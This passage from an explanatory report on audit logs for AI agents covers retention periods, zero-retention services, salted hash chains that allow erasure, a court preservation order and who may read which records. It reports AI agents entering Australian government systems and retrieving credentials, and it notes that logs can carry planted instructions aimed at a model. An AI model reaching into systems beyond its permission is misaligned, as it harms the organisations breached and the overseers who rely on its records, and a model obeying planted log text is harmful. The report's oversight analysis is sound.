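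The organisation whose systems an agent accessed needs old records too. If Services Australia had kept its server logs for 90 days, it would have had two days left to copy the entries for 19 June when it confirmed the vulnerability on day 88. If it had kept them for 30 days, those entries would already have been deleted, and it would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agent took.

That account changed. According to Information Age, OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The later statement, reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The tabled emails do not explain the difference, but a company can correct a first account like this only while it still has the records. Even then, one party's records may not be enough to judge an incident. In another of the Australian cases,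 agents used an exposed access key to query the Victorian health department's reporting system, and OpenAI says that whether the information should have been accessible depends on the agency's own access policies.

A year is a sensible minimum for keeping the short entries described earlier, which contain the time, tool, permission and result. That would have covered all of these delays, though only just for the oldest part of OpenAI's review. The full text of prompts, files and replies is bulkier and more sensitive, so the firm could delete most of it sooner. Once somebody raises a concern, the firm has to stop deleting the relevant records.

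### What does zero retention leave for an audit?

Some customers want the platform to keep nothing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep an eligible API customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting.

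This protects a hospital or a bank from a leak at the platform, but it also means the accounting firm may hold the only copy of its model calls. If the firm edits or loses that copy, a client in a dispute cannot get another from OpenAI.

If the firm still had its copy, a signed receipt would repair some of the damage, because the firm could use the fingerprints in the receipt to show that the copy was genuine.

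The platform's internal steps are harder to recover. OpenAI's description of zero retention mentions the alerts that automated systems raise, but no record of checks that pass. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers whose content it does not store. Such a result could show that a classifier flagged a request, but an auditor would need the request from the customer to judge whether the flag was right. An auditor could read Codex's encrypted reasoning only if the customer and OpenAI both cooperated.

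OpenAI is also trying to find misuse that only shows up across many requests, such as repeated attempts to get past a safeguard. On 19 August it announced a system for this called Private Safety Processing. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. A second option, still in development, would store the content at OpenAI, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. The customer can then investigate with its own records and decide whether to share them.

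Under this design, the operator holds most of the evidence an auditor would need. That is reasonable when the operator is investigating, but less so when the operator is the suspect, because OpenAI would know that something serious had happened in a certain category but would have no text to show a regulator. OpenAI's post is a preview and reports no measurements of how well the system detects anything.

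If a customer's agent had entered the Medicare portal in June under zero retention, and no automated check had raised an alarm, OpenAI would have had no transcripts to review in August. Only the customer or Services Australia could have found the intrusion.

### What does it cost to keep everything?

OpenAI's review shows how much data a large laboratory may have to search. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that the company is searching 50 petabytes of records (about 50 million gigabytes) and spending more than $500,000 a day to do it. With the help of AI, it is working back month by month to look for things such as unauthorised access, password actions and exposed credentials, and it has notified more than 100 organisations.

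Storing 50 petabytes would cost about $1 million a month at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, far less than the roughly $15 million cost of the review. An ordinary operator's short entries cost almost nothing to store. At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, an agent that logs 10,000 events a month would produce about 61 megabytes a year.

A large archive can support a negative finding only if it covers the activity in question. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no evidence of similar breaches of Australian government websites. To judge this finding, an outsider would also need to know what share of all runs those transcripts represent and how often the search misses a known case.

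The more serious risks come from what the records contain. If an agent reads a payroll file, a log with full tool results contains everyone's salary. If it retrieves a password, anyone who can read the log can use that password. The Medicare agent retrieved credentials, so a full transcript of its run would be dangerous to store unprotected until somebody had changed them. The harness can reduce this risk by recognising passwords and access keys and replacing them with labels before it writes the entry, though it will miss some. A client's unpublished accounts and a company's source code are harder to recognise automatically.

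Agents can also read logs. In one of the Australian cases, an OpenAI model sent requests through the public crime-mapping tool of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, and the bureau's system returned operational logs along with its configuration. The agent would have received any secrets in those logs. Operators also use models to search their own logs, and a log that contains the full text of web pages and emails may include instructions somebody planted for the next model that reads it. A model that reviews logs should therefore have no tools for sending messages or changing files.

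### Erasing an entry without breaking the chain

Long retention conflicts with privacy law when a person asks for their data to be deleted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions including records a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. Deleting an entry from a hash-chained log also breaks the chain.

The solution is to keep personal content out of the chain from the start. For each entry, the harness generates a salt, a long random number that it uses only once, and calculates

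fingerprint = H(salt, content)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. It then stores the parts separately:

| In the chain | In a separate store |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | The content, for example the recipient and text of an email |
| Tool | The salt |
| Fingerprint of salt and content | |
| Hash of the previous entry | |

While the content and salt exist, an auditor can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody has changed the content. To honour a request for erasure, the firm deletes the content and the salt, including copies in backups, but leaves the chain alone, so every link still matches. The auditor can still see that an entry existed and when, but can't read it.

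The salt matters because without it, people can work out a short text from its fingerprint by guessing. Suppose the firm had fingerprinted only the invoice total, in whole euros up to 100,000. Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, but a computer that calculates a million hashes a second could try all 100,000 amounts in a tenth of a second and find the match. Anyone with a list of the firm's clients could find an email address just as easily. Deleting the content would then achieve little, because people could still recover it from the fingerprint.

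With a random 128-bit salt, someone who has only the chain would have to guess the salt as well. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts, so trying them all for one suspected amount would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion guesses a second. This protection fails if the salt is stored in the chain, where it would survive the deletion. Each entry also needs its own salt, because deleting a shared one would make every other entry uncheckable.

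Bindschaedler and colleagues give each entry its own encryption key, so the firm can use a similar method and delete the key to make the text unreadable. With either method, the time and the tool remain in the record, and in a small firm these may be enough to identify an employee. The chain should therefore hold as few personal details as possible, and even recipients and user numbers should go in the separate store.

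An operator could also misuse erasure to get rid of an embarrassing email, so each deletion needs a new entry in the chain with the date, the reason and the person who authorised it. If the firm had erased 40 emails the day after a client complained, the auditor would at least know it had.

### A court order to keep what users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers suing OpenAI argued that deleted conversations might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them, including chats that users had deleted because they were private.

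OpenAI objected that the preservation order overrode its promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The publishers' worry was also legitimate, because a party to a lawsuit should not keep destroying records that may be evidence against it. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days.

The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because there was nothing to preserve. Zero retention protected them more reliably than a 30-day limit, which a court can suspend, but it would have protected a customer hiding misconduct just as well.

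An operator can make such a conflict less severe by indexing its log by client, date and tool. It can then offer to preserve the records relevant to a dispute and continue deleting the rest. The 2025 order was so broad partly because nobody could tell in advance which conversations contained the newspaper's text. A court that wants records about one client's emails in March has less reason to order a company to keep everything.

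### Who needs to see what?

What each reader can see should depend on what they need to find out. The accounting firm needs a detailed record of its own run, but a client who receives an unexpected email doesn't need to see other clients' invoices. The GDPR gives a person in the EU the right to a copy of their own personal data, which is narrower than a right to the log. An organisation such as Services Australia needs to know which commands an agent ran on its servers, when it ran them, and which files it took, whether or not any personal data was involved.

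Auditors and regulators can usually work from a complete list of log entries with the content left out, then ask for the text of the entries they select. Whoever holds the records should also log each access to them, because curious employees may be tempted to look through everyone's prompts and files.

| Reader | Needs to see | Can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own harness log; the model that answered each request; every classifier action on its requests | How the classifier works; other customers' records |
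| Affected person or organisation | What the agent did to them or their systems, and when; their own data in readable form; who approved the action | Other people's data; the rest of the run |
| Auditor | The full list of entries in scope; checkpoints from their outside holder; the content of entries the auditor selects; a list of deletions | Content outside the sample |
| Regulator | The records of every company involved, including the platform's; when each company learned of the incident; what each has deleted | Content unrelated to the investigation |
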